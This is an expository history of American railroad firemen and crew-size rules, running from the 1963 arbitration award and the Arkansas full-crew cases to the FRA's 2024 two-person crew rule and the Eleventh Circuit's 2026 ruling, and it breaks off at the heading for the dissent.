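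The last two figures are consistent, since 18,000 is 60 percent of 30,000. Horowitz's estimate of about 32,000 freight and yard firemen in 1958 also fits. The 40,000 figure is the outlier, probably because it is a count of people rather than jobs. Seniority lists included men who worked only occasionally and some who had not worked for years, which is why the award needed separate terms for them. Other evidence suggests that no more than 30,000 were at work. Emergency Board No. 164's *PEB 164 Report*, on a dispute that began in December 1963, says that the firemen's union represented about 27,800 employees on the largest railroads, including passenger firemen and the hostlers who moved locomotives around engine terminals.

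The railroads therefore eliminated 18,000 jobs under the award, while the larger numbers refer to the jobs at stake before it. With the union's veto limited to 10 percent, the railroads might have eliminated up to 27,000 of 30,000 jobs. They eliminated about 9,000 fewer, apparently mainly because regular firemen with more than two years' service could stay until they left, transferred or retired, and because the award ran for only about two years. The award also did not cover jobs that state full-crew laws protected. Some of the 18,000 jobs disappeared when their holders moved to other work, although the railroads later spoke of 18,000 men "terminated".

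### After the award expired

Different parts of the award expired on different dates. Under the act, an award filed on 26 November 1963 would take effect on 25 January 1964 and could last until late January 1966. But Emergency Board No. 177 and the firemen's union, in its notices, both gave 31 March 1966 as the date for the firemen. The agreed delay in 1964 probably explains the difference. On 28 March, Holtzoff (1966) was already considering the parties' rights after the award ended, in *Akron & Barberton Belt R. Co. v. Brotherhood of R. Train.* That case concerned trainmen and switchmen, whose part of the award had presumably run its full two years by then.

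When the firemen's part of the award expired, the union argued that the 1950 agreement was back in force and that the railroads had to put firemen back on their diesels. It struck twelve railroads by the emergency board's count (Time reported eight) and went back to work on 3 April after a court order. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967), the D.C. Circuit rejected the union's view that the earlier rules had returned. It held that the award had set a new baseline that would last until the two sides changed it by the usual steps. The railroads could not use the expired award to eliminate more jobs, but they did not have to restore those already eliminated. The court also found that the railroads had broken their duty to bargain with the firemen over what would follow the award.

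The two-year award had thus produced a lasting change, and it mattered a great deal which jobs a railroad had dealt with before it expired. Galveston Wharves, a small Texas carrier with one yard and five regular crews, had listed all five crews during the award, and the union had vetoed one. The other four kept their firemen because the engines had no dead-man controls. The company ordered the controls early in 1965, but late deliveries and faulty equipment kept it from finishing the installation until December 1966, about nine months after the award had expired. On 3 January 1967 it announced that it would abolish four firemen's jobs the next day.

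The union argued that the company was too late, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1969. It read the award as creating a rule that these crews needed no fireman whenever the controls worked, and it found that this rule had outlived the award even though the company had not yet been able to use it. The judges declined to consider the harsh consequences that the union foresaw. Their reading also implied that if a control broke down, the engine would need a fireman again until someone repaired the control. At Galveston the firemen had spent more than two years standing in for a device that the arbitrators thought could do the essential part of their job. Lawsuits over the expired award were still running in January 1970, when Corcoran (1970), in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, ruled on more of them.

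### The 1970 plan to merge two jobs

In November 1965 the firemen served notice that they wanted most of the lost jobs back, and in January 1966 the railroads responded by demanding complete freedom over the remaining ones. Neither side moved much until 1969, when the firemen's union merged with three others, including the brakemen's, to form the United Transportation Union. The emergency boards had long asked whether the brakeman could do the fireman's work. Before the merger, assigning him that work meant taking jobs from one union and giving the work to another, but afterward the same union represented both.

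Frederick Livingston mediated between the two sides from January to June 1970. They agreed on the outline of a settlement but then disagreed about portable radios. The union struck three railroads on 7 July, and the carriers threatened to shut down the rest. President Nixon appointed Emergency Board No. 177 the same day, with Livingston as chairman.

The board heard the union's evidence that accidents had increased since the award, and medical testimony on the stress of working without a fireman, but did not find it strong enough to reverse the earlier panels' conclusion. It based its recommendations on terms the parties had almost agreed on. A new job would combine the fireman's duties with the brakeman's on road trains and with the yardman's in yards. No new firemen would be hired, and existing firemen would keep their jobs until they left. Firemen whom the award had pushed into worse positions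 would get one day, which the board called "Sadie Hawkins Day", to choose among the available jobs in order of seniority. In return, the union would stop opposing the repeal of state full-crew laws. The board left the two sides to settle how to share the savings because it had not seen enough data to recommend a division.

The plan was not based on a new judgment about safety. It assigned both the fireman's work and the firemen to a single job, so no one had to be dismissed. That was a good way to end a labor dispute, but it could have worked equally well whether or not the fireman mattered for safety.

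### What removal saved and what it cost

The railroads told the 1970 board that bringing back 18,000 firemen would have cost $233 million in 1969, on top of the $179 million they were paying the firemen they still had. Together, these costs would have equaled about two-thirds of the railroads' net operating income that year. The board also recorded that the industry had saved over a billion dollars in the six years since the award. That averages roughly $170 million a year, which is plausible if annual savings grew to $233 million as the jobs disappeared.

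The estimates are less consistent when divided by the number of men. Restoring 18,000 jobs for $233 million works out to about $12,900 per job, but the roughly 20,000 firemen then employed cost about $9,000 each. Keeping a job filled all year can take more than one man, and some of the 20,000 may have worked irregularly, so the gap is not necessarily due to exaggeration. The board did not explain the gap, and it gave no total for severance pay, guaranteed earnings and moving expenses, which would have to be subtracted from the billion dollars.

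When the railroads stopped hiring firemen, they also stopped training engineers, because firemen had become engineers by spending years in the cab next to one. This loss did not show up in the accounts of any single train. Emergency Board No. 154 had foreseen the problem and said in a footnote that the parties should negotiate a training program if too few firemen remained. By 1970 the union was presenting statistics on a shortage of engineers, and some 4,000 engineers were 65 or older. The board wanted compulsory retirement at that age, for safety and to open places for the remaining firemen, but this would have made the need for replacements more urgent.

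According to Emergency Board No. 208, the settlement of 19 July 1972 required each railroad to maintain enough firemen in each district for passenger trains, hostling work and the training of future engineers, but did not require one on any particular freight or yard run. The fireman's job therefore became an apprenticeship instead of closing to newcomers, as the 1970 board had recommended. The United Transportation Union's *National Training Agreement* (1997), which reprints the companion agreement with later amendments, makes the job the only route to becoming an engineer. New firemen had to start a training course within a year of being hired. The course lasted at most six months and combined classroom teaching with trips on which the trainee drove under the engineer's direction. Trainees who failed the final examination twice lost their jobs.

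Firemen had received real training, and the railroads had to replace it when they removed them. But the training did not require a fireman on every train. A six-month course with practice runs on selected trains replaced a system that, on some railroads, had required a minimum period of service before promotion. The cost of training also became visible. Railroads now had to pay a weekly training wage and provide instructors and lodging, whereas they had previously gotten trained engineers as a by-product of a job they wanted to abolish.

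### The last board

The training job lasted until the 1980s. On 22 June 1985 the United Transportation Union and most of the large railroads agreed on a national contract that would send the elimination of firemen to arbitration if negotiation failed. Each craft in the union could veto the contract. The committees for the brakemen, conductors, engineers and other crafts approved it, but the firemen's committees rejected it by 46 votes to 43. The firemen's representatives maintained that the agreements of the 1970s had settled the matter permanently, and they worried about what an arbitrator would decide with no guarantee of jobs or income. By then about 5,000 firemen's jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

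President Reagan appointed Emergency Board No. 208 in August. It held its formal hearings on a single day, and the railroads told it that they would not argue about whether freight and yard diesels needed firemen, because earlier panels had settled that. The board agreed and went further than those panels, writing that the fireman's duties had "disappeared by 1960". That does not match the record, because in 1963 the railroads themselves accepted that most of the freight fireman's work was necessary, and Board 282 found that he was doing useful work. Only some of the duties had ceased to exist, and the rest had passed to other people or to devices. Board 208 said that the unions' preserving the jobs for 22 years after Award 282 was a tribute to their bargaining. Its 1985 report is good evidence of how long a required position can outlast the case for it, but it adds almost nothing on safety.

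The board dropped the idea of arbitration and recommended that the fireman's job end as its holders left, with a voluntary reserve program for those still working. It made no separate finding on passenger trains, where the earlier panels had kept the fireman, even though the industry was trying to end his job there too. The union's president, Fred Hardin, still argued that firemen could make running repairs, keep watch and assist the engineer. The union's spokesman argued that the job trained future engineers, who came from the ranks of firemen. Conrail, the big northeastern freight railroad, had already agreed separately with the union that June to draw its future engineers from the trainmen.

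## Whether accidents rose after the firemen left

The 1963 arbitration award made it possible to compare accidents before and after the railroads removed firemen. *The Effect of the Removal of the Firemen on Railroad Accidents, 1962-1967* (Fisher and Kraft, 1971) reports that the hours firemen worked fell by 20 percent in the year after the award and by 1967 were less than half the 1963 total. Accidents on American railroads rose by 50 percent over the same period. Fisher and Kraft tested whether the link between these changes was statistically significant. Unions and railroads had already been arguing about the link in court for several years.

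Accidents were already increasing before the firemen left, and much else on the railroads was changing, so the 50 percent rise alone does not show how many accidents firemen would have prevented. The longest argument about this concerned Arkansas, where state law kept firemen on trains.

### Six people in Arkansas, four across the line

Arkansas had two full-crew laws. The 1907 act required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of 25 cars or more, on railroads with at least 50 miles of line. The 1913 act required an engineer, a fireman, a foreman and three helpers for switching cars over public crossings in cities of a certain size, on railroads with at least 100 miles of line. On steam trains the laws effectively added only one brakeman or helper, but on diesels they added the fireman as well.

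According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), Indiana was the only state besides Arkansas that required six people on a freight train, and it did so only for longer trains. The railroads that sued Arkansas ran smaller crews in every state that bordered it. Within Arkansas, seventeen short lines were exempt and ran with crews of two to six.

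The same train could therefore need a larger crew in one state than in the next. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific* (1968), the railroads' lawyer describes a Missouri Pacific run from Coffeyville, Kansas, to Van Buren, Arkansas, mostly through Oklahoma. Four people took the train as far as Greenwood Junction, where two more joined for the last six miles. On the way back, the two got off at the junction and took a taxi to town. At Texarkana, the state line ran through the Missouri Pacific yard, so four people did the switching at one end and six at the other.

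The Supreme Court had upheld these laws in 1911, 1916 and 1931, and in 1958 Arkansas voters had rejected repeal by 162,748 votes to 130,465. The railroads sued again in April 1964, just as they were about to cut crews elsewhere. They first won by arguing that the federal arbitration law had displaced the state laws, but the Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a trial on the evidence, at which more than 100 witnesses testified.

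### The trial court's finding

In October 1967 the three trial judges struck the laws down. They found that by the mid-1950s at the latest, the diesel fireman and the third brakeman had generally stopped performing significant safety functions. They relied mainly on comparisons with smaller crews elsewhere. Railroads throughout the country had run freight trains with five people or fewer for years, safely in the judges' view. The short lines in Arkansas, which used the same cars and switched them the same way, seemed to have had no safety problems from smaller crews.

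The judges were less impressed by the accident statistics, which they called "not entirely satisfactory either way". Accidents rose and casualties fell from 1964 to 1966, but both trends had started before the award. The judges concluded that the cuts had no substantial effect on safety, except that fewer employees were on duty to be hurt. They did not know why accidents were increasing and thought it "pure speculation" to connect the increase with crew size.

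That last step is weak. If no one knows why accidents are increasing, it is also speculative to say that crew size has nothing to do with it. The court's second argument didn't depend on the statistics. Even if a third lookout added some safety in every situation, the judges thought the gain "negligible and speculative and not worth the cost". The railroads put that cost at $7.6 million a year. The court accepted that the net cost was lower, because smaller crews created expenses of their own, but was sure it was still very heavy.

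### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

On 18 November 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the trial court had made "a legislative judgment wholly beyond its limited authority". The evidence on the need for firemen was conflicting and to a considerable extent inconclusive. Many railroad employees had described incidents in which a fireman on lookout helped avert a serious accident. The trial court had also recognized that accidents increased from 1964 to 1966, while crews were shrinking.

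At the oral argument, the railroads' lawyer had answered the employees' testimony. He said that about 40 employees had appeared as experts, that most had worked on smaller crews or watched them at work, and that none could name an accident that happened because a crew had fewer than six people. Both accounts can be true. A fireman who calls out a warning remembers the near miss, but when a crew without a fireman has a collision, nobody can be certain that a fireman would have seen the danger in time. Each kind of testimony is therefore likely to favor the side that relied on it.

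The Court also found no meaningful estimate of the cost. The railroads had added up the wages of the people they considered unnecessary without subtracting the extra pay that engineers received for working without a fireman, the additional overtime, or the cost of slower work in terminals and on the road. The unions claimed that these items canceled much of the saving, and the Court said it had no way of knowing. The Court upheld the exemption for short lines as well. Trains on at least one of them ran no faster than 35 miles per hour, while the limits on the longer lines were 65 and sometimes 75, so legislators could reasonably think the longer lines more dangerous.

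Arkansas could win on inconclusive evidence because the railroads had to show that its laws no longer had a reasonable connection with safety. The Supreme Court did not find that firemen made trains safer. The justices summarized some of Arbitration Board 282's findings to show that legislators should decide the question, but said they did not mean that the trial court should have accepted any of them. Their reasoning would also have let Arkansas repeal its laws. In 1966, New York's legislature dropped its minimum sizes for freight and switching crews but kept requiring a fireman. New York's highest court upheld that requirement by four votes to three a few weeks before the Supreme Court heard the Arkansas case.

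### What the national figures can bear

The unions could also cite the government's own alarm. In a 1968 letter to the head of the Federal Railroad Administration, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described "progressively worsening trends" and gave these figures:

| Measure | 1961 | 1966 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train accidents | 4,149 | 6,793 | +64% |
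| Train accidents per million train-miles | 7.09 | 11.29 | +59% |
| Deaths in train accidents | 158 | 214 | +35% |
| Damage to track and equipment | $50.4 million | $99.0 million | +96% |
| Loss of and damage to freight | $9.3 million | $18.6 million | +100% |

The table starts three years before the award took effect, so part of the increase cannot be due to the award. The safety board's preliminary count for 1967 was 7,089. If that was 50 percent above 1963, as Fisher and Kraft's figure implies, there were about 4,730 accidents in 1963, and the count had grown by 14 percent in the two years before the award. By a rough calculation, four more years of growth at that pace would have produced about 6,130 accidents in 1967. The earlier trend does not account for the remaining 960 or so, about 40 percent of the increase since 1963.

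This estimate is fragile because it assumes that both sources counted the same accidents and extends a trend of only two years. The 50 percent figure is also rounded. The unexplained part would be about 300 accidents if the real increase was 45 percent, and about 1,500 if it was 55 percent. It would also include the effects of everything else that changed after 1963.

Railroads had to report a train accident if it did more than $750 worth of damage, a threshold that stayed the same from 1957 through 1974 (Federal Railroad Administration 1977). As wages and prices rose, accidents that would once have cost $700 to repair began to cost $760 and entered the statistics without any change in safety. For this reason, Savage argues in *The Economics of Railroad Safety* that counts of collisions and derailments can be meaningfully analyzed only from 1975, when the government began adjusting the threshold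 for inflation. The later counts also cannot simply be joined to the earlier ones. *Accident Reporting Information*, an appendix to a 1978 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the 1975 rules also changed which repair costs counted toward the threshold and how railroads classified causes.

The railroads' lawyers gave this as the main reason for the increase in reported accidents. It may explain much of that increase, but not the increase in damage. If all 2,644 additional accidents in 1966 had been minor ones costing $1,000 each, they would have added $2.6 million to the damage to track and equipment. That damage rose by $48.6 million. Consumer prices rose by less than 10 percent over those five years, so inflation accounts for only a small part of the rest. Either serious accidents had become more common, or each one was wrecking more equipment or more expensive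 equipment.

Total train-miles, calculated from the safety board's figures, rose by only about 3 percent between 1961 and 1966, while road traffic grew much faster. A Federal Railroad Administration table shows that collisions between trains and motor vehicles at crossings rose 32 percent over the same period, from 2,931 to 3,862. The rate per million registered vehicles rose only about 5 percent, from 38.3 to 40.3. A lookout on the left side of the cab ought to help prevent these collisions. But their number had already risen by 9 percent in 1963, before the cuts began, and it fell in both 1967 and 1968, when railroads had far fewer firemen than before the award.

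Railroads were putting more freight on each train. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter of the same congressional study, reports that railroads carried 33 percent more ton-miles of freight in 1970 than in 1960. A longer train has more couplings, wheels and brakes that can fail, so accidents per train-mile can increase even if each car is as safe as before. The union concluded that longer trains needed larger crews.

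The same chapter attributes the growing cost of accidents mainly to the industry's poor finances. A railroad that is short of money can put off replacing its rails, and a fireman watching for signals can do little about a rail that breaks under the twentieth car. In Savage's figures for 1996, defects in track and structures caused 48 percent of derailments but only 4 percent of collisions, while operating practices, such as mistakes in switching or signaling, caused 78 percent of collisions. The proportions were probably different in the 1960s, but it makes sense to look for the fireman's influence in collisions and not in total accidents.

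### Collisions and crew errors

The union's lawyer, James Youngdahl, told the justices that collisions "skyrocketed" exactly when most firemen left freight trains. He said that accidents caused by passing stop signals, failing to set handbrakes, running through switches and not keeping a lookout had also increased sharply from April or May 1964. This was the union's best statistical argument, because inflation and worn track would not cause a sudden rise in a particular month.

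The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because firemen's hours fell by only 20 percent in the first year. Brakemen's jobs were also disappearing, under a separate part of the same award. Brakemen often set the handbrakes and threw the switches, so errors in those tasks could have increased because there were fewer brakemen, even if the firemen had made no difference. Martin Lucente, the railroads' lawyer, also pointed out that many reported collisions happened in yards, where a freight car rolled too fast into another with nobody nearby.

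The recorded causes of the accidents were uncertain too. Before 1975, federal clerks decided the cause of each accident from a description written by the railroad. In 1972 the National Transportation Safety Board asked for a study of accidents attributed to "Negligence of Employees" because it suspected that poor operating rules, inadequate instruction or badly designed equipment had caused some of them. The count of crew errors may therefore include accidents that a larger crew would have had just as often.

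The casualty figures seemed to favor the railroads, but the result depended on how casualties were measured. Lucente said that casualties in train accidents had fallen by 25 percent between 1961 and 1967. When a justice asked whether this was simply because fewer people were on the trains, Lucente conceded that it could account for some of the decline. Youngdahl objected that the railroads had divided casualties by ton-miles, which were growing quickly while crews were shrinking, and he wanted casualties per hour worked instead.

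Savage's figures for all railroad employees show why the choice between total deaths and deaths per hour matters. Deaths on duty rose from 112 per billion hours worked in 1960 to 130 in 1970, an increase of 16 percent. Total hours fell by 38 percent over the decade, so those rates imply that the number of deaths fell by more than a quarter, from about 206 to 149. Most of these employees never worked on a locomotive, so the figures do not isolate the effect of removing firemen, but they do show that a fall in total casualties was poor evidence that the work had become safer.

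### Comparing the changes in two groups

A better way to deal with the other influences is to compare railroads that removed their firemen with railroads that kept them. Inflation, for example, should raise reported accidents in both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents per million train-miles rise from 10 to 12 on the railroads that removed firemen and from 10 to 11.5 on those that kept them. The first group's rate rose by 2, but 1.5 of that would probably have happened anyway, as it did in the second group, so removing firemen would account for only 0.5.

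The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If track was deteriorating faster on the railroads that removed firemen, some or all of the 0.5 would be due to the track. If those railroads were installing better signals, the signals could be offsetting part of the harm, and the true effect would be more than 0.5.

The Arkansas record compared a group of railroads that still had firemen on about 67 percent of their freight and yard jobs with a group that had them on about 33 percent. Collisions rose by 31 percent in the group with more firemen and by 17 percent in the group with fewer, apparently between 1964 and 1966. Even the railroads did not claim that removing firemen prevented collisions. When a justice asked whether they were saying that smaller crews were safer, Lucente said no, only that four people were as safe as six. The 14-point gap suggests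 that other differences between the groups were large enough to hide a modest effect of the firemen.

The starting year also mattered. Youngdahl said that between 1962 and 1966, collisions rose less in the group with more firemen. Both sides could be right, because neither 1964 nor 1962 is a good baseline. The cuts began in the spring of 1964, so a comparison starting that year would miss part of any immediate jump. A comparison starting in 1962 includes two years before the award, when the groups may have been diverging for other reasons. Using 1963 would have avoided both problems, although any single year can be unusual.

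The groups differed by only about a third of the fireman jobs, so comparing them would show only about a third of the fireman's full effect. If removing every fireman would have increased collisions by 15 percent, the expected gap was about 5 percentage points. The railroads also weren't assigned to the groups at random. The award let regular firemen with more than two years' service stay, so a railroad that had hired few people recently would have kept more of its firemen. Such a railroad might well have had declining traffic and less money for maintenance.

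Arkansas offered another comparison, since its crews stayed the same size while those in neighboring states shrank. Lucente reported that casualties from train operations fell by 13 percent in Arkansas between 1961 and 1966, and by 16 percent in the other states where the same railroads ran. He concluded that the larger crews had achieved nothing. But cutting a crew from five people to four leaves a fifth fewer people on board to be hurt, so casualties might have been expected to fall considerably more outside Arkansas even if the danger to each person had not changed. The cuts were in effect for less than three years of the period, which would reduce the expected gap. The union said that accidents had increased more slowly in Arkansas than in states with smaller crews. The two claims do not contradict each other, because the union was counting accidents and the railroads were counting casualties.

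The railroads had some supporting evidence from the engineers, who had stayed on the locomotives. The engineers' union collected reports from its members and concluded by January 1966 that removing firemen had not harmed safety. Its president wrote to a Senate committee chairman that engineers were moving their trains "efficiently and safely". The engineers' opinion carries some weight because they would have been among the first to be hurt in a collision. But they had also received a raise for working alone, initially $1.50 a day in freight service, and we could learn little about a small increase in a rare event from a survey of people who had not had an accident.

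### The union's charts in 1970

The union tried again before Emergency Board No. 177 in July 1970, arguing that expert testimony and econometric charts linked the higher accident rates to the reduction in firemen. The railroads submitted exhibits intended to prove that the changes in accident rates had little or nothing to do with whether a fireman was in the cab. They added that new technology since the award had made firemen even less necessary.

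National totals cannot settle whether the loss of firemen raised the number of accidents. From 1964 the number of firemen fell year after year, while prices, road traffic and the weight of trains rose. Because all of these changed steadily while the accident rate rose, each would appear linked to it, and statistical methods have little basis for separating their effects. That would require places or times in which the number of firemen changed and the other things did not. The years after the award expired come closest. In 1966 the railroads lost the power to eliminate more jobs under it, but accidents kept increasing, from 7,089 in 1967 to 8,095 in 1970 according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-39* (2012), which leaves out crossing accidents. So at least part of the upward trend continued without large new cuts. The fixed $750 threshold was still adding minor accidents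 to the count as prices rose, and the earlier cuts could have had a delayed effect, for example through a shortage of well-trained engineers.

Emergency Board No. 177 rejected the union's case without publishing an analysis of the charts. It said that most of the evidence repeated what earlier panels had heard. The board asked the union to show that firemen were needed, whereas the Supreme Court had asked the railroads to show that the Arkansas laws had no reasonable connection with safety. Because neither side proved its case, Arkansas could go on requiring firemen after 1968, and railroads elsewhere did not have to bring them back after 1970.

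## How the two-person crew rule was written and upheld

The argument over who has to prove what came up again when American freight trains were down to two people. Crews had shrunk from about five in the 1960s to two by the 1990s: an engineer and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads had only an engineer. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size until the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, adopted one in April 2024. The railroads went to court, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

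### A proposal, a withdrawal and a second proposal

In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The next month the FRA asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group could not agree on a recommendation. In March 2016 the agency proposed a rule that would have required at least two people on most trains. It exempted operations that the agency considered low-risk, including most that had used one-person crews since before 2015, but allowed no exemption for trains carrying certain hazardous materials.

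The FRA admitted in the proposal that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, during the first Trump administration, because its accident records did not establish that one-person crews were less safe and because it thought a rule would hold back automation. In effect, anyone who wanted a mandatory second crew member had to show that trains without one were more dangerous.

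The FRA also declared that its decision not to regulate barred states from setting their own minimum crew sizes. This kind of federal override of state law, called negative preemption, would have let railroads run one-person crews even in states that had banned them.

In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, canceled the withdrawal order. The judges treated the order as a nationwide one-person crew rule. The public had commented on a proposal to require two people and had no reason to expect the opposite. The FRA had also given no safety or economic justification for overriding state laws. The lack of data now weakened the agency's case, because it did not know whether one-person crews were as safe and so had a poor basis for forbidding states to require two.

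The FRA proposed a new two-person rule in July 2022. It received about 13,500 comments over 146 days, more than 98.5 percent of them in favor. That margin is weak evidence about safety because it reflects who cared most about the outcome, but the incidents that some commenters described later mattered in court. The agency published the final rule on 9 April 2024, and it took effect on 10 June. The FRA still lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits, but this time it treated uncertainty as a reason for caution and required many railroads to show that one person was enough.

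### Who may run a train with one person

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) sets a default of two crew members, normally an engineer and a conductor. Both must travel with the train and be able to talk to each other directly. The rule treats a train as having a one-person crew if its conductor follows in a truck and helps when needed.

The 2024 rule guarantees that a second person is on the train to set hand brakes, look for a fault or talk to firefighters. The conductor usually rides in the locomotive cab, but the rule does not require this, so it does not guarantee the second lookout beside the engineer that the fireman's defenders had mainly argued for.

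The exceptions depend on the railroad's size and on what the train carries. Regulators sort railroads into Class I (the largest), Class II (regional railroads), and Class III (the roughly 600 short lines).

| Operation | What the railroad must do to use one person | FRA approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled trains, plant loading and dumping, and certain tourist and passenger trains | Nothing under this rule | No |
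| Work trains of up to 4,000 trailing tons, helper locomotives, and locomotives running without cars | Adopt safety operating rules and fit an alerter | No |
| Class II and III freight operations that had used one person for at least two years when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA, adopt the operating rules and fit an alerter; hazardous cargo may continue | No |
| Other Class II and III freight operations without the listed hazardous materials | Notify the FRA before starting, adopt the operating rules and fit an alerter | No |
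| Class I freight trains, other freight trains with the listed hazardous materials, and new passenger operations that are not exempt | Petition for special approval with a risk assessment, then report every year | Yes |

The listed hazardous materials are those that regulators consider most dangerous. The stricter terms apply to a train with 20 or more carloads of certain materials, or a single carload of a kind that the Department of Homeland Security classes as security-sensitive.

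A smaller railroad that uses the notice route has to write operating rules for keeping in touch with the lone crew member, finding the train if contact is lost, and responding to accidents, chemical releases and blocked crossings. These arrangements must be at least as safe as a two-person crew. But the railroad makes that judgment itself and can start without waiting for the FRA to respond, so the FRA has to find and act on any problem afterward.

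Special approval puts the work on the railroad, in these steps:

1. The railroad files a petition covering 15 topics, including the route, the type of track, the top speed, the length and weight of the trains, and the hours one person would work.
2. It attaches a risk assessment, which lists the hazards of removing the second person, estimates the risk from each, and estimates it again with the railroad's countermeasures in place.
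3. It states, with supporting evidence, that the operation would be as safe as one with two people, or safer.
4. The FRA publishes the petition and takes public comments for 60 days.
5. The FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the petition, and it can attach conditions.
6. If it approves, the railroad reviews the operation's safety each year and reports by 31 March. It needs fresh approval for any material change.

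Under the 2022 proposal, an operation only had to be "consistent with railroad safety". The final test, "as safe or safer", sets a clearer baseline but is hard to meet using accident statistics, because the FRA itself could not tell from its data whether one-person crews were less safe. The agency eased this difficulty by accepting a qualitative risk assessment, a quantitative one or a combination of the two, after first proposing to require a quantitative one.

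The railroad compares one-person and two-person crews hazard by hazard. If a stopped train blocks a crossing and an ambulance has to get through, a conductor on board can walk back and uncouple the cars. A railroad with one person on the train might station a conductor in a truck nearby and estimate how long the truck would take to arrive. The Canadian royal commission examined the fireman's job in a similar way, and both approaches have the same weakness, since one person may end up covering several duties at once.

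The rule reverses the emergency board's 1963 plan, which put the burden of proof on the union. A large railroad now has to keep a second crew member until it shows that operating without one is safe.

### Alerters

An alerter serves the same purpose as a dead-man control, but it monitors whether the engineer is doing anything, such as moving the controls. If he does nothing for a set time, it sets off lights and sounds, and if he still does not respond, it brakes the train to a stop. It therefore also catches an engineer who has slumped on the pedal, which a dead-man control can miss.

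The time an alerter allows depends on the train's speed. Below 20 miles per hour it is between 110 and 130 seconds, and a train moving at 20 miles per hour covers about two-thirds of a mile in two minutes. An alerter also cannot help when the engineer is awake but mistaken, because someone who has misread a signal will keep working the controls.

Earlier federal rules had required alerters only on locomotives that ran faster than 25 miles per hour, which left out many short lines. The 2024 rule also requires them on slower trains with one person on board. Railroads that already ran such trains got two years to install alerters. The FRA estimates that alerters account for about $4.4 million of the rule's $6.6 million cost over ten years. Arbitration Board 282 had made a similar bargain over dead-man controls on yard engines.

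### State crew laws

Arkansas could enforce its full-crew laws in the 1960s because no federal rule overrode them. The FRA now expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, since Congress wants railroad safety rules to be nationally uniform. The agency argued that railroads would otherwise face a different requirement in every state, and those requirements might not be based on any safety analysis.

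A federal minimum with exceptions can be looser than the state law it replaces. If a state required two people on every freight train, a short line there could drop to one after notifying the FRA, provided the train carried none of the listed materials. Even so, sixteen states filed a brief supporting the rule. The railroads took a risk by challenging it. If the court had struck it down, state minimums could have applied again, because the Ninth Circuit had already canceled the earlier attempt to override them. The Eleventh Circuit mentioned the agency's expectation but did not rule on whether it was correct.

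### The case against the rule

Six railroads and two trade associations filed challenges in several appeals courts, and a random draw sent all the cases to the Eleventh Circuit. The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large carriers, led one group. In their July 2024 brief, the railroads predicted that labor costs would surge (Chiem, 2024, *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule*). But both sides agreed that the Class I railroads already had at least two people on every main-line train, so the railroads stood to lose money they might have saved later.

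An unusual alliance defended the rule at oral argument in June 2025. The FRA had adopted it under President Biden, but a Justice Department lawyer defended it under the second Trump administration. The union SMART-TD, which represents train crews on all the large railroads, had joined the case on the FRA's side, and its lawyer appeared alongside him (SMART-TD, 2025).

A railroad that had hauled ordinary freight with one person for many years still needed special approval to add the listed hazardous cargo, and the short lines said this requirement served no safety purpose. They also objected to alerters on slow trains. They asked why an operation had to be two years old to continue by giving notice, and whether it would lose that right if the railroad changed hands.

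The court rejected all of this. It thought the FRA could reasonably ask for either a safety record or a risk assessment before one person took charge of dangerous cargo. It also saw no contradiction in the alerter requirement, since a slow train may be less dangerous in general but still need a backup when nobody else is aboard. The short lines had not raised the two-year and ownership points while the FRA was writing the rule, so they could not raise them in court.

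### Why two judges upheld it

The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to issue rules "as necessary" for every area of railroad safety. The railroads read "necessary" as "essential" and concluded that the FRA could not act without enough evidence that a second person improved safety. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, joined by Judge Embry Kidd, read the phrase as letting the agency decide when to regulate, so long as a rule was reasonably related to safety. The railroads wanted something like the test of essential work that Board 282 had applied to firemen, but under the majority's reading, useful work can be enough to justify a required position.

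The majority then considered whether the FRA had used its power reasonably. It did so only as a fallback, because the railroads had left that argument out of their opening brief. The judges accepted four grounds for caution:

- Trains were getting longer, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen.
- Research on how crews work together raised concerns about leaving one person alone.
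- Positive train control, a system that automatically stops trains to prevent certain collisions and derailments, was still new and sometimes failed.
- Commenters described cases in which a second person had prevented harm. One former engineer told how his conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to warn a small child on the track.

The railroads dismissed such stories as anecdotes and said no data supported the rule. Rosenbaum replied that major train accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and that demanding statistical certainty would force the FRA to wait for enough of them to happen. That is a fair point about rare events, but like the Canadian union's argument for a dedicated lookout, it would support a third crew member just as well. The rule's approval route limits it only if the FRA is willing to grant approval.

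As in the Supreme Court's ruling on Arkansas, the judges left an unsettled question to the body that had made the rule and did not find that a larger crew was safer. The same deference would probably have protected the FRA if it had only withdrawn its proposal in 2019, because the Ninth Circuit objected to the nationwide permission that came with the withdrawal.

The majority also held that a 2008 law requiring large railroads to run their own risk-reduction programs did not take away the FRA's authority over crew size. It ruled that the agency had not voided the rule by missing a twelve-month deadline for finishing it. The Association of American Railroads had itself argued in an earlier case that a missed deadline was no reason to strike down a rule.

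### Judge Branch's dissent

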